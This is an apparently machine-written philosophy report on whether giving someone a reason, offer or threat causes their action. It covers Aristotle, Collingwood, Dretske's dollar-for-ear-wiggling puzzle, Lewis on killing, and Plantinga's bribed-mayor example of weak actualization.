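# Causing someone to act and bringing it about that they act

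## The question and the terms it needs

One person can get another to act by moving her body, altering her brain, threatening her, deceiving her, paying her or giving her an argument. Philosophers of action, judges and behavioural scientists need to tell these methods apart because the difference bears on who deserves blame for the act and on whether consent or a promise counts. Many of them use the word "cause" to mark the difference. In their usage, a shove causes a person to stumble into the road, but an argument does not cause anyone to do anything, since the listener can reject it. But arguments, offers and warnings do make a difference to what people do, and making a difference to something looks very much like causing it.

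Anna tells Ben at the station that no more trains will run tonight, and Ben takes the bus. Had she kept quiet, he would have stayed on the platform. If her words made the difference, in what sense did she not cause him to take the bus? Hardly anyone would say that hearing this news made Ben's act unfree, but someone might argue that it did. Anna's words made the difference to Ben's act. Whatever makes the difference to an event is a cause of it. If one person causes another to act, the second person does not act freely. So Ben did not take the bus freely. The most likely flaw in this argument is that "cause" changes meaning between the second premise and the third.

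In the broad sense, a cause is anything that helps to produce an outcome, including an offer or argument that someone freely acts on. In the narrow sense, to cause someone's act is to produce it in a way that rules out her free choice. Neither sense makes both the second and third steps of the argument true. The second step is plausible only in the broad sense. The third is true by definition in the narrow sense, but in the broad sense it would imply that every useful piece of advice interferes with someone's freedom.

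The question depends on which sense of "cause" is meant. In the broad sense, Anna did cause Ben to take the bus, and nothing follows about his freedom. In the narrow sense, the question is whether she got him onto the bus in a way that left him no choice. The fact that her words made the difference does not help to answer this, because a shove would also make a difference.

Some philosophers will object that no act is free if earlier events made it inevitable. On this view, if Anna's words and the state of Ben's brain together made the bus ride inevitable, broad causing does threaten freedom. This dispute about free will and determinism is serious, but it cannot explain why a warning differs from a kidnapping, because if inevitability takes away freedom, it does so in both cases.

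In this report, the influencer is the person who gets another to act, and the target is the person who acts. "Bring about" refers only to getting someone to act through their own choice. So Anna brought it about that Ben took the bus, but she did not, in the narrow sense, cause him to take it.

### The wind and the cargo

The contrast is old. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle names two things that make what a person does involuntary, compulsion and ignorance. His test for compulsion is strict: the moving principle must lie outside the person, who contributes nothing. His examples are a man carried off by the wind and a man carried off by people who have him in their power. He then turns to harder cases. In one, a captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm. In another, a tyrant who holds a man's parents and children orders him to do something base, and will kill them if he refuses.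 Aristotle observes that nobody throws goods away voluntarily in the abstract, and he allows that such acts are open to debate. He concludes that they are mixed but closer to the voluntary, since the man chooses them at the time and the movement of his limbs begins in him.

Bad weather made the difference in both of the cases at sea, but in different ways. In one, the wind moves the man's body as it would move a sack of grain. In the other, the storm leads to the loss of the cargo only because the captain sees the danger, weighs losing the cargo against losing the ship, and throws the cargo overboard, which he would not have done if he had valued the goods above his life.

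Aristotle's test counts very little as compulsion, though, and what it does count is hardly action at all. The man in the wind does not do anything. Hyman's *Three Fallacies about Action* briefly mentions a case that falls between his and the captain's, in which A frogmarches B. A acts on B, but B is also walking, so he is the agent of an action of his own. The example shows that the narrow sense of "cause" has real instances, since one person can cause another to *act*, and not merely cause her body to move, while leaving her no choice.

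Hyman's account of the voluntary is looser than Aristotle's account of compulsion. Voluntariness is, roughly, a matter of choice as against compulsion, which may be physical, psychological, moral or of some other kind. He asks whether a man threatened with a gun hands over his wallet voluntarily, and whether a prisoner under torture voluntarily names his associates. He suspects that such questions may be answerable only case by case, once the details are known. That caution seems right. The tyrant's victim decides and acts, yet few people would say that he acted freely in the way that Ben did. Whether an act came through the agent's choice is a separate question from what options he had left. It remains in dispute whether a threat like the tyrant's excludes free choice, and so counts as causing in the narrow sense.

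### Affording a motive

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943) described a use of "cause" on which causing and freedom do not conflict. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) he separated three senses of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) sets out with their defining passages. In sense I, to cause another person's act is to give that person a motive for it. The act must be free and deliberate, and the person doing it must be conscious and responsible. Sense II belongs to practical sciences such as medicine and engineering, where a cause is an event or state of things that people can produce or prevent, and by doing so produce or prevent something else, as when a doctor calls a mosquito bite the cause of malaria. Sense III belongs to theoretical science, where the effect must happen if the cause does, with no further conditions,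 and cannot happen without it.

Collingwood thought that people get into difficulties when they answer a question about one kind of cause by naming a cause of another kind. In his illustration, a car stops on a steep hill. A passing physicist explains that the top of the hill is farther from the earth's centre than the bottom, so the car needs more power to climb. A man from the Automobile Association holds up a loose cable and points out that the engine is running on three cylinders. Both are right, but the driver can only do something about the cable.

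Popa (2016), in *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation*, explains that a cause in sense I, which gives someone a motive, has two parts. The *causa quod* is a situation that the agent believes to exist, and the *causa ut* is the purpose she wants to achieve. When a traveller hears a forecast of snow and cancels her trip, the *causa quod* is the coming snowstorm and the *causa ut* is her wish not to be caught in it. In Ben's case, the *causa quod* is that no trains are running and the *causa ut* is to get home. Anna supplied only the *causa quod*. On this usage, saying that she caused him to take the bus means that he took it freely, so it would be contradictory to conclude from her causing it that he was not free.

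One may doubt whether this is causation at all. Collingwood held that a motive is a logical ground of the act, not a condition that precedes it, and Popa reads his three senses as three kinds of explanation rather than a theory of what causation is in nature. Donald Davidson later argued that the reasons for which people act are causes of their acts in the ordinary sense. The present question can be answered without settling that dispute, because Collingwood's distinction is between concepts, and two concepts may apply to the same thing. Anna's announcement gave Ben a motive. It was also an event that she could produce or withhold, and thereby produce or prevent his bus ride, which is sense II. Similarly, an advertiser who counts how many customers each message brings in is thinking about them in sense II, while customers who are asked why they bought the product will answer in sense I.

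A more serious problem is that sense I is too broad. The gunman gives his victim a strong motive for handing over the wallet. A liar also gives his victim a motive, since the *causa quod* need only be a situation that the agent believes to exist. Collingwood's definition requires the act to be free and deliberate but provides no test for whether it is. The definition shows that one person can cause another to act without taking away her freedom, but it doesn't settle which motives do take it away.

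The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person acts on. The two can differ. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that counts in favour of the tax, but a corrupt chancellor may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Having a reason to do something also does not settle whether to do it. Someone has a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, but if they see that it will embarrass a guest, they also have a reason not to, perhaps a stronger one. For most purposes here, a reason is a consideration that counts, or seems to the agent to count, in favour of an act.

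An influencer can supply such a consideration in several ways. She can point out one that already exists, as Anna did. She can create one by attaching a benefit or a penalty to an option, as offers and threats do; economists call this an incentive. Or she can create only the appearance of one by lying. All of these afford a motive in Collingwood's sense. People object to only some of them, and they call the objectionable ones "coercion" or "manipulation". Coercion is typically getting someone to act by a threat that makes the alternatives unacceptable. Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor open persuasion and seems to misuse the target's beliefs, emotions or habits. The exact conditions for both are disputed.

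### What agents cause, and what causes them to act

A second ambiguity concerns the target's action. Many philosophers say that to act at all is to cause something. Hyman defines an action as bringing about or causing some kind of change, and uses the two verbs interchangeably. On his view, to melt butter is to cause it to melt. He mentions that "bring about" could be given the broader meaning and "cause" kept for indirect cases, such as moving one's hand with a machine, but he sees no need for this. Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, says the view that all acting is causing is perhaps common enough to count as orthodoxy. She defends it against the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who seem to have treated pushing and bending things as simple doings.

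Steward holds that an action is an agent's causing of a result, not a separate event that precedes the result and produces it. She compares this to a printer printing a page. Inside the printer, the carriage moves and ink passes to the paper. These events are among the causes of the page's coming out, but neither any one of them nor their sum is the printer's printing of the page. The whole printer does the printing, and does it where the printer is. Hyman similarly concludes that "a causing is not a cause", because the alternative leads to a regress. If Mary's rocking of the cradle were itself an event that caused the cradle to rock, that event would rock the cradle, and its rocking of the cradle would have to be another event that caused the cradle to rock, and so on without end.

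Two different causal claims are true of Ben. The first is that he caused his arm to go up when he hailed the bus. Here an agent causes a result, and something of this kind is true of every action, free or not; the man whom A frogmarches also causes his own legs to move. The second is that Anna's announcement caused Ben to hail the bus. Here an event causes an action, and only this kind of claim raises the puzzle. Ben's causing his arm to go up does not imply that anything caused him to hail the bus, or that nothing did.

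Steward writes about what agents do to things, so applying her view to speakers and listeners is a further step, but her distinction between causal agents and causal factors carries over well. Someone who hears a knock at the door at night and wonders what caused it wants to know who is there, not a law about the sounds wood makes when struck. Someone who asks what raised the crime rate wants factors, which are circumstances that regularly accompany the effect. When one person gets another to act, there are two agents and any number of factors. Ben is the agent who took the bus. Anna's announcement is one of the factors that made the difference, along with the cold night and how much money he had. Her words are therefore part of the explanation even though Ben was the agent, and he is not just another factor between her words and the ride.

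Ordinary verbs do little to keep this distinction clear. As Hyman points out, people say that Louis XIV built Versailles and that Stalin killed millions, knowing that neither man did it with his own hands. If someone hires an assassin, people will say that he killed the victim or that he did not "actually" kill him, depending on what they want to stress. English speakers can use a verb like "kill" even when the death came about through another person's choice, so the verb doesn't show whether that choice was free.

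### Five questions to put to a case

If neither the word "cause" nor making a difference distinguishes the warning from the shove, we need more specific questions. Five questions cover most of what people want to know when they ask whether one person made another act. They overlap, but a single case can do well on one and badly on another.

1. **Did the influence work through the target's choice?** The wind bypasses the man's choice altogether, and the storm needs the captain's. Frogmarching shows that the answer can be no even when the target is doing something.

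2. **Would different reasons have changed the act?** A person is responsive to reasons if she would have acted differently had there been sufficient reason to, and she had seen it. Ben would have skipped the bus had a friend offered him a lift. Someone with a severe phobia of lifts may choose the stairs and yet be such that nothing anyone could tell her would have got her into the lift, so a yes to the first question does not guarantee a yes to this one.

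3. **Were the beliefs it relied on true?** Ignorance is Aristotle's other ground for calling an act involuntary. Hyman gives the example of a man who crosses his garden and treads on an ant without knowing it: he takes the step voluntarily but does not kill the ant voluntarily. If the trains were running all along and Anna knew it, Ben still chose, and would still have responded to other reasons, but what he was responding to was her invention. If she was honestly mistaken, his belief was just as false, though she did not deceive him.

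4. **Were acceptable alternatives left, and if not, who removed them?** Ben lost the train, but the railway took it from him and Anna only told him so. The weather cornered the captain, and the tyrant cornered his victim on purpose. Much depends on the word "acceptable", since the victim could in principle refuse and let his family die.

5. **Was the target able to weigh the matter?** A person may have true beliefs and decent options and still be too young, too drunk, too frightened or too rushed to compare them. Had Anna shouted her news as the last bus was pulling away, Ben might have jumped on before it occurred to him that he could walk home.

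## A dollar for wiggling one's ears: does an offer cause the act?

Anna gave Ben a reason to take the bus by telling him something that was already true, whereas a person who makes an offer creates the reason. Dretske (1992), in *The Metaphysics of Freedom*, gives the example of offering Jimmy a dollar to wiggle his ears. Because of the offer, Jimmy believes that wiggling them will earn him a dollar, and since he wants the dollar, he does it. Dretske compares this with pressing a button that sets off a bell. Someone who presses the button makes the bell ring, and she also rings it. So why doesn't someone who offers Jimmy a dollar make him wiggle his ears? And why doesn't that person wiggle them?

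The puzzle troubles compatibilists, who think that people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do. A compatibilist will often say that Jimmy acted freely because his own beliefs and desires led him to act. But something else caused him to have those beliefs and desires. The argument has four steps:

1. The offer causes Jimmy to believe that he will earn a dollar by wiggling his ears.
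2. This belief, together with his desire for the dollar, causes him to wiggle his ears.
3. Causation is transitive: if one thing causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third.
4. So the offer causes Jimmy to wiggle his ears.

Offers are only one instance of the problem. As Dretske points out, anyone who follows the causes of a person's beliefs and desires back far enough will come to factors over which that person had no control, and by the same reasoning these factors caused the act too. Jimmy's wiggling then seems to have the same causal structure as the ringing of the bell. In Dretske's words, "The only difference is the switch." (He leaves threats out of the argument, since he thinks that what makes an act done under threat involuntary is a moral matter.)

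Dretske's two questions need separate answers. Even if the offer caused Jimmy to wiggle his ears, it would not follow that the person who made the offer wiggled them. Someone who talks a friend into painting a fence has helped to get it painted but has not painted it herself. Dretske uses a theory of what an act is to deny that the offer caused Jimmy's act, and a theory about fragile causal chains to explain why he did not wiggle Jimmy's ears himself.

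### Are reasons causes?

Many philosophers once rejected step 2. Candlish and Damnjanovic (2013), in *Reasons, Actions, and the Will*, recall that when Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes, many of his contemporaries were sure that reasons could not cause anything. If someone explained that Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, they denied that the explanation identified his decision as a cause of his kneeling.

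Queloz (2017), in *Two Orders of Things*, traces this conviction to Ludwig Wittgenstein and the philosophers he influenced. Earlier writers such as John Locke had held that a movement is voluntary if an inner act of will causes it. Gilbert Ryle objected that if the act of will must itself be voluntary, another act of will must cause it, and so on without end. Wittgenstein denied that any single ingredient separates voluntary movements from involuntary ones. He thought the difference lies in the surroundings of the movement and in what the person can do, such as keep still when asked.

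G. E. M. Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein's, accepted that there are mental causes but denied that the reasons for which people act are among them. Alvarez gives her examples in *Agents, Actions and Reasons*. A man marches up and down because martial music has excited him, or jumps because he sees a face at the window. Hearing the music and seeing the face are mental causes. If he jumps to reach a book on a high shelf, he has a reason for jumping, but Anscombe thought it a mistake to call that reason a cause. On her view, Dretske's offer of a dollar is likewise a reason for wiggling one's ears, not a cause of it.

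A. I. Melden had a more technical argument, which Queloz also describes. A cause and its effect must be logically independent, but a reason for an act is logically connected to the act. Jimmy's reason is to earn a dollar by wiggling his ears. We cannot state that reason without mentioning the wiggling, so it cannot be a cause of the wiggling.

Davidson replied that causation holds between events however people describe them, whereas logical connections hold between descriptions. If a stone broke a window, "the cause of the breakage caused the breakage" is true by logic alone, yet the stone still broke the window. Likewise, Jimmy's coming to believe that he can earn a dollar may cause the wiggling even if we have to mention the wiggling to say what he believes. Some of Davidson's opponents also argued that causes work by general laws, while someone who acts on a reason today may have the same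 reason tomorrow and not act on it. Davidson answered that we can know that a particular stone broke a particular window even though hardly anyone knows a law that predicts which blows will break which windows.

Davidson's main positive argument is that a person can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, without performing it for that reason. Jimmy might want the dollar and know that wiggling his ears will earn it, but wiggle them only to make his sister laugh. Davidson's explanation is that Jimmy's wish for the dollar did not cause the wiggling. This is a strong argument. Both of Jimmy's reasons fit the act into an intelligible pattern, which is what Wittgenstein's followers could say reasons do, but only one of them explains what he did.

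Even so, Davidson needed some version of Anscombe's distinction. As Alvarez explains, he himself saw that a reason must cause an act in the right way. The thought of the dollar might excite Jimmy so much that his ears twitched before he had decided anything. His belief and desire would then have caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, but he would not have made it for that reason. Philosophers call such cases "deviant causal chains". Someone who thinks reasons are causes will say that the causes of the twitch and the wiggle work in different ways. Anscombe would say that only the twitch has a mental cause. For the question of freedom, it matters more that both sides recognise the difference than which side describes it correctly.

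Rejecting step 2 would not refute the conclusion either. Jimmy would not have wiggled his ears if nobody had offered him a dollar. The offer therefore helped to produce the wiggling, which is all the broad sense of "cause" requires.

### The act as a process

According to *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), Dretske sides with Davidson and starts from the thesis that reasons make sense of behaviour by causing it. He tries to stop the argument at a later step, by asking what exactly the reasons cause.

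If Jimmy moves his ears, they move, but they might also move because someone tugs them. Dretske writes M for the movement of the ears and C for the event inside Jimmy that causes it. He identifies Jimmy's behaviour with C's causing M. The movement is only the last part of this process, its product. If C consists of Jimmy's reasons, the process is an action. If C is some other internal cause, the process is unintentional behaviour, such as snoring or blinking. Steward's view that an action is an agent's causing of a result is similar, but for Dretske the cause is a state inside the agent.

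It therefore follows from the first three steps only that the offer causes C, that C causes M, and so that the offer causes M, the movement of Jimmy's ears. The act is C's causing M, and the argument has not established that the offer caused that. McCann (1993), in *Dretske on the Metaphysics of Freedom*, takes Dretske to avoid the conclusion by holding that something may cause each component of an action without causing the action. Dretske can then accept that reasons are causes and that causation is transitive, and still deny that he caused Jimmy to act.

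Anyone defending this has to say what else could cause a process if causing its first part does not. Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) distinguishes two kinds of cause, which Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates with a thermostat. When the temperature in Ludwig's house drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heater. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. That is explained by the structuring cause, which is what the person who wired the system did some time in the past. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, a later paper by Dretske, gives the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes.

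Dretske thinks that reasons explain behaviour in the way structuring causes do. Physiology can tell us which inner state set off Jimmy's ear movements, while his reasons explain why a state of that kind leads to ear movements at all. On this theory, the connection comes from learning. Because an inner state indicates something about the world, such as the presence of food, learning gives that state control over a movement that brings a reward. A desire also has to be present. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains this with the thermostat again. The sensor registers the room's temperature, but the furnace comes on only if the room is colder than the setting.

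Ludwig makes several objections to this theory of reasons. If someone had existed for only five minutes, we could still explain what he did by his reasons, even though he would have no history of learning. Ludwig also objects that a belief is not tied to any particular movement. If a man believes that you have insulted him, he may do nothing, insult you back, hit you, or start plotting against you, depending on what else he believes and wants. According to Dretske, an inner state becomes a belief with a certain content only once it has come to cause a movement because of what it indicates. Ludwig objects that the state's having this content therefore cannot explain how it came to cause the movement.

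The insult objection is especially hard to answer in Jimmy's case. He may never have earned money with his ears before, and if he were prouder, the same belief about the dollar might make him walk away. It is unclear what past learning could have connected that belief with wiggling his ears. But Dretske might be wrong about how reasons explain acts and still be right that an act is a process. If so, the offer may still cause the parts of Jimmy's act without causing the act itself.

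### Triggering a process

McCann attacks this last claim. He argues that whatever triggers the first element of a causal sequence causes the whole sequence. Someone who pushes over the first domino in a row causes the whole row to fall, not just the first domino. So if the offer causes Jimmy's belief, and the belief causes his ears to move, the offer causes the whole process, which on Dretske's theory is Jimmy's act.

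Dretske's own distinction between triggering and structuring causes seems to support McCann here. In Ludwig's account of the thermostat, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause of the thermostat's *turning the heater on*, which is a process, and both kinds of cause are causes of the same thing. McCann notes that some of Dretske's remarks in *Explaining Behavior* suggest that he might accept this. McCann also uses the bell example against him. Pressing a button is an action, so on Dretske's theory it is a process that begins inside the person who presses. Yet it causes the bell to ring. If such a process can trigger something else, why couldn't it be triggered itself?

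A defender of Dretske could reply that only a structuring cause of an act counts as making someone do it, and that the structuring cause of Jimmy's act is his upbringing, or whatever gave him his interest in money. McCann answers that Jimmy wanted money before the offer but had no reason to wiggle his ears, and that the offer completed his reason. Since Dretske holds that an agent's reasons supply the structuring cause of his act, the person who completes the reason may also be putting that cause in place.

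A passage in *Postscripts to "Causation"* (Lewis 1986) also supports McCann, although it is not about offers. Lewis observes that when people say an economic depression caused a wave of bankruptcies, they may mean only that each bankruptcy depended on some part of the depression, not that the whole depression caused the whole wave. He calls this "piecemeal causation" and thinks that in such a case we may simply call the one a cause of the other. Lewis also regards raising one's arm as a long process that starts in the brain and ends only when the arm has risen. If Jimmy's act is a process of that sort, every part of it depends on the offer, his belief directly and the movement of his ears through that belief, so by Lewis's standard the offer caused the act.

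Dretske could reply that C's causing M is more than C and M together, and that the offer does not cause the connection between them. That may be true, but the cold did not make the connection between the thermostat and the heater either, and nobody concludes that the cold did not cause the thermostat to turn on the heater. So McCann's objection seems to succeed. It would fail only if nothing outside the agent could trigger the first element of the sequence. Timothy O'Connor holds such a view. According to *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism*, he identifies a free act with the agent's causing of an event, where the cause is the agent and not something that happens inside her. A person is not an event, so an offer cannot trigger her. But this requires people to be a special kind of cause, whereas Dretske's C is an ordinary state of Jimmy's that, according to step 1, the offer produced.

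### Why the person making the offer does not wiggle the ears

If the offer caused Jimmy to wiggle his ears, we still need to explain why the person who made it did not wiggle them. Dretske points out that the reason can't be that the effect had to pass through Jimmy. He *can* wiggle Jimmy's ears by setting off a reflex, just as people make each other blink by moving a hand suddenly towards the face. Joel Feinberg had discussed a principle from legal theory that we do not trace a result back past a fully voluntary act. Dretske instead uses an idea from Lewis.

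Lewis was trying to say what distinguishes killing from the many other ways of causing someone to die. The Big Bang, for example, is a cause of every death but has killed nobody. Or suppose that Lewis writes a strong recommendation that gets a candidate a job. The candidate who loses out takes another job, displacing a third person, who moves elsewhere, meets someone and has children. If Lewis had not written the letter, those children and their descendants would never have lived, and so would never have died. His letter is a cause of their deaths, but he has not killed them.

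Lewis considers and rejects several ways to mark off killing. The causal chain need not be short, since a murderer could plant a bomb with a thousand-year fuse. It need not be likely to work, since he could attach the bomb to a random device with a low probability of setting it off. The killer need not be able to foresee the result, since a person can kill a guest by serving him food that triggers a fatal allergy no one could have discovered. The chain can even run through someone else's action. If you give a host poisoned chocolates and he innocently offers them to his guest, you kill the guest.

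Lewis suggests that what matters is how sensitive the causal chain is to circumstances. The descendants' deaths depended on a huge number of details, and a small change in any of them would have led to different people being born. But if someone shoots a victim at point-blank range, only something extraordinary could prevent the death. He thinks the same may hold for other verbs of this type, such as "break", "wake" and "bake". Dretske applies the idea to "wiggle". The bell will ring as long as the wiring is sound, but whether Jimmy's ears move depends on whether he wants a dollar, trusts the person offering it and minds looking silly, among other things. Like Lewis, Dretske warns against confusing sensitivity with improbability. The bomb with the random device may be unlikely to explode, but the explosion does not depend on a series of coincidences.

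McCann objects that the results of a person's own acts can be just as sensitive and still be hers. A golfer may sink a very long putt across a bumpy green on a windy day, even though a slightly stronger gust or a longer tuft of grass would have sent the ball past the hole. If sensitivity does not stop her from sinking the putt, it is not clear why it should stop Dretske from wiggling Jimmy's ears.

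Insensitive chains create the opposite difficulty, and Lewis himself discusses one. Suppose you tell the host that the chocolates contain poison, and pay him to serve them anyway. We no longer say that you killed the guest, though you may be just as guilty. But a hired killer may be completely dependable, like the dull thug Lewis imagines, who would never think twice about killing for a small fee. When you hire him, the chain from your act to the death is as secure as if it ran through a strong machine. So a chain can pass through another person's act without being sensitive. McCann remarks that on this point Lewis may not agree with the argument that Dretske's agency does not extend to Jimmy's ears.

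Lewis explains what we say about the thug by our habit of respecting other people. We normally assume that someone will consider many things before making a serious decision, so we cannot take his decision for granted. We talk about the thug in the same way, although he has done nothing to deserve it. Lewis is unsure whether the person who hires the thug really is a killer and we are too polite to say so, or whether the meaning of "kill" has an exception for cases where someone else knowingly kills. He doubts that there is a real question about which version is right.

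This explanation does not fit Jimmy well, whatever its merits for killing. Lewis says it is not disrespectful to take for granted that a host will offer his guest chocolates he believes to be harmless, because that is not a weighty choice. Wiggling one's ears is not a weighty choice either. Suppose that Jimmy has wiggled his ears for a dollar every day for a year and has never refused. He is now more reliable than many mechanical devices. It would be no insult to rely on him, but it would still be false that the person with the dollar wiggles Jimmy's ears.

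A simpler explanation is that Jimmy knows what he is doing and does it for a reason. We describe the two hosts differently because the unsuspecting host does not know that he is killing anyone, while the host who takes the money does. When someone knowingly does the thing in question, we say that he did it and that the other person got him to do it. The man whose family the tyrant is holding also knows what he is doing and has a reason for it, and he, not the tyrant, performs the base act. Our reluctance to say that Dretske wiggled Jimmy's ears is therefore no evidence that Jimmy was free.

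### If causation is not transitive

Step 3 is still open to attack. Lewis makes causation transitive by definition. One event depends on another if, without the other, it would not have happened or would have been much less probable. One event causes another if a chain of such dependence connects them, even if the last event does not depend on the first. Suppose a reliable system is running and will very probably produce some effect. Someone throws a switch that turns it off and starts an unreliable system, which happens to produce the effect. Throwing the switch made the effect less likely, but Lewis still counts her act as a cause, because the working of the unreliable system depended on the switch, and by then the effect depended on the unreliable system.

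Others, including Hitchcock (2001) in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, reject transitivity. In one well-known counterexample, someone throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns purple and then ignites something flammable nearby. The salts caused the purple fire and the purple fire caused the ignition, but the salts don't seem to have caused the ignition. A natural explanation is that the salts changed only the colour of the flames, while the heat of the flames caused the ignition. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, thinks that the word "cause" covers both dependence, which is not transitive, and production, a transitive relation in which one event brings another into being.

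If the salts are a genuine counterexample, the argument about Jimmy is invalid, because its first two steps could be true and its conclusion false. But Jimmy's case differs from the fire, because the offer gave him the belief that he would earn a dollar by wiggling his ears, and that belief is what moved him to wiggle them. The conclusion also does not need the chain. Jimmy would not have wiggled his ears without the offer, so his act depends on it directly. The chain matters only if there was a substitute, for instance if Jimmy's sister was about to make the same offer. Then he would have wiggled his ears anyway, and to show that Dretske's offer was a cause, we would have to point out that it produced the belief he actually acted on.

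Giving up transitivity does not help the compatibilist much either. Without it, the fact that Jimmy's reasons have causes from before his birth would not show that all those causes also caused his act. We would have to examine each one separately, but many would still count as causes of his act, because he would not have wiggled his ears if his parents had never met or if the Big Bang had not occurred.

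The offer caused Jimmy's act in the broad sense, and so did many things over which he had no control. Compatibilists deny that this made the act unfree. They can also accept Dretske's remark about the switch, because the difference between the switches may be all they need to call the act free. Pressing the button will ring the bell no matter what reasons there are for silence, whereas Jimmy would probably have kept his ears still if someone else had offered him two dollars to do so.

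## The bribed mayor: two formal definitions of bringing about a free act

Two definitions of bringing about an act allow one person to bring about another's act while leaving her free to refuse. The first, from the philosophy of religion, depends on claims about what a person would freely do in a given situation. For example, nobody offered Jimmy two dollars to keep his ears still, yet it seems natural to say what he would have done if someone had. The second, from the logic of action, relies instead on claims about what it would be rational for the person to do.

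### Strong and weak actualization

In *The Nature of Necessity*, Plantinga (1974) asks whether an omnipotent God could have created free people who never do wrong. He counts a person as free with respect to an act only if no causal laws and earlier conditions determine whether she performs it. Compatibilists would reject this definition, but the distinction he builds on it is useful to them too.

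Plantinga at first uses "bring about" as a rough synonym for "cause it to be the case". In that sense not even God can bring it about that someone freely refrains from an act, because if God causes her to refrain, she does not do so freely. Plantinga then imagines an atheist replying that God could place a person in a certain situation and leave her free, knowing that she would refrain. On this reply, God would have brought it about, in a broader sense, that she freely refrained.

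Plantinga has a term for each sense. To *strongly actualize* a state of affairs is to cause it to be actual. To *weakly actualize* a state of affairs S is to strongly actualize some state of affairs S\* such that, if S\* obtained, S would obtain. Someone who weakly actualizes another person's free act causes the situation in which that person acts, but not the act.

His example is Curley Smith, the mayor of Boston, who opposes a proposed freeway because it would destroy the Old North Church and other old buildings. The Director of Highways offers him $35,000 to drop his opposition, and Curley accepts. The Director then wonders whether Curley would have accepted $20,000.

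Let S be Curley's freely dropping his opposition, and let S\* be the Director's offering him $35,000. The Director causes S\* by making the offer. If he were to make it, Curley would freely drop his opposition, so the Director weakly actualizes S. He does not strongly actualize it, because nothing he does determines that Curley will accept. Plantinga's God also creates Curley and makes him free, whereas the Director has to work with the freedom, finances and greed Curley already has.

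What an influencer can weakly actualize depends on the target. There is a possible world in which Curley accepts $20,000 and another in which God does the same things but Curley refuses. God cannot make the second world actual if Curley would accept in that situation, and cannot make the first actual if it is false that he would. Plantinga concludes that there are possible worlds that even an omnipotent being could not have made actual, and that whether Curley takes the bribe is up to Curley. The Director faces the same limit and has far fewer situations to choose from.

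Weak actualization is too broad to define influence. Plantinga discusses an account of conditionals on which "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B is true in the possible world most like ours in which A is true. If A is true, that world is our own. Suppose the Director coughed at breakfast on the day Curley gave in. On this account, it is true that if the Director had coughed, Curley would have dropped his opposition, so the Director weakly actualized Curley's change of mind by coughing. This does not matter for Plantinga's purpose, which is to find out what God could have made actual. But to describe how one person influences another, we have to add that the target would not have acted as she did without S\*. This condition rules out the cough, since Curley would have dropped his opposition anyway, but not the bribe, since he would have gone on opposing the road without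 the money.

### What makes it true that he would have accepted?

In asking about the $20,000, the Director assumes that there is an answer. Plantinga thinks there is, though he admits he has no conclusive argument. He imagines that a colleague indignantly refuses his offer of $500 for a dishonest letter of recommendation. If they later discuss what the colleague would have done for $50,000, they may not know the answer, but they will assume there is one.

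Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, denies this. The issue goes back to the 1580s, when Jesuit theologians, among them Luis de Molina, held that God governs history without determining what people do. They believed that God knows what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation, which they called "middle knowledge", and arranges situations accordingly. One of their favourite texts was a story in the first book of Samuel. David has settled his men in Keilah, and he asks God whether Saul will come and whether the people of the city will hand David over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither thing happens.

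Adams asks what could make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed. An ordinary prediction can be true because the predicted event later occurs, but this siege never occurred. David's staying does not logically imply a siege. It also can't have made a siege causally inevitable, since Saul would then not have acted freely in the sense at issue. That leaves Saul's intentions and character, but people sometimes change their minds or act out of character. So Adams thinks that Saul's character can only make it true that he would *probably* have besieged the city. By the same reasoning, Curley's greed makes it true only that he would probably have taken $20,000.

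The possible-worlds account of conditionals does not seem to help. Take two worlds in which the Director offers $20,000 and which are exactly alike until Curley replies. He accepts in one and refuses in the other, and there seems to be no reason to count either as more like our world. Plantinga replies that worlds can also resemble each other in which conditionals are true in them. If it is true in our world that Curley would have accepted, then the world in which he accepts is to that extent more like ours. This reply shows that the account allows for an answer, but it cannot explain what makes the answer true, because it uses the conditional to decide which world is closer. Adams similarly complains that the account gives us a new way to state the attempted solutions but does not add one.

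Plantinga also replies that if Curley took $35,000, he would surely have taken $36,000, even though there are possible worlds in which he refuses it. Adams agrees, but for a different reason. Curley did accept a bribe, and a slightly larger offer would not have made him less likely to accept. His actual acceptance therefore helps to make the conditional true. It gives no such support in the $20,000 case, since nobody can infer from his taking $35,000 that he would have taken $20,000.

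Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the “Grounding Objection”*, defends the Jesuit view. He quotes Plantinga's remark that it is clearer that some conditionals about free acts could be true than that every truth needs the kind of ground Adams wants. Craig adds that many truths do not depend on the existence of a suitable object. For example, no dinosaur makes it true that dinosaurs are extinct. He also argues that if we specify the circumstances completely, a free agent placed in them must either perform the act or not, so one of the two conditionals must be true.

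The comparison with dinosaurs is not very convincing. If "dinosaurs are extinct" were false, there would be a dinosaur somewhere. But on the Jesuit view, two worlds could match in everything that happens and in everyone's character, and differ only in whether Curley would have accepted an offer that nobody made. Craig's second argument is not convincing either. Curley would certainly have either accepted or refused, but it does not follow that there is a particular one of these he would have done, just as the fact that a coin would have landed heads or tails does not imply that there is a particular side it would have landed on.

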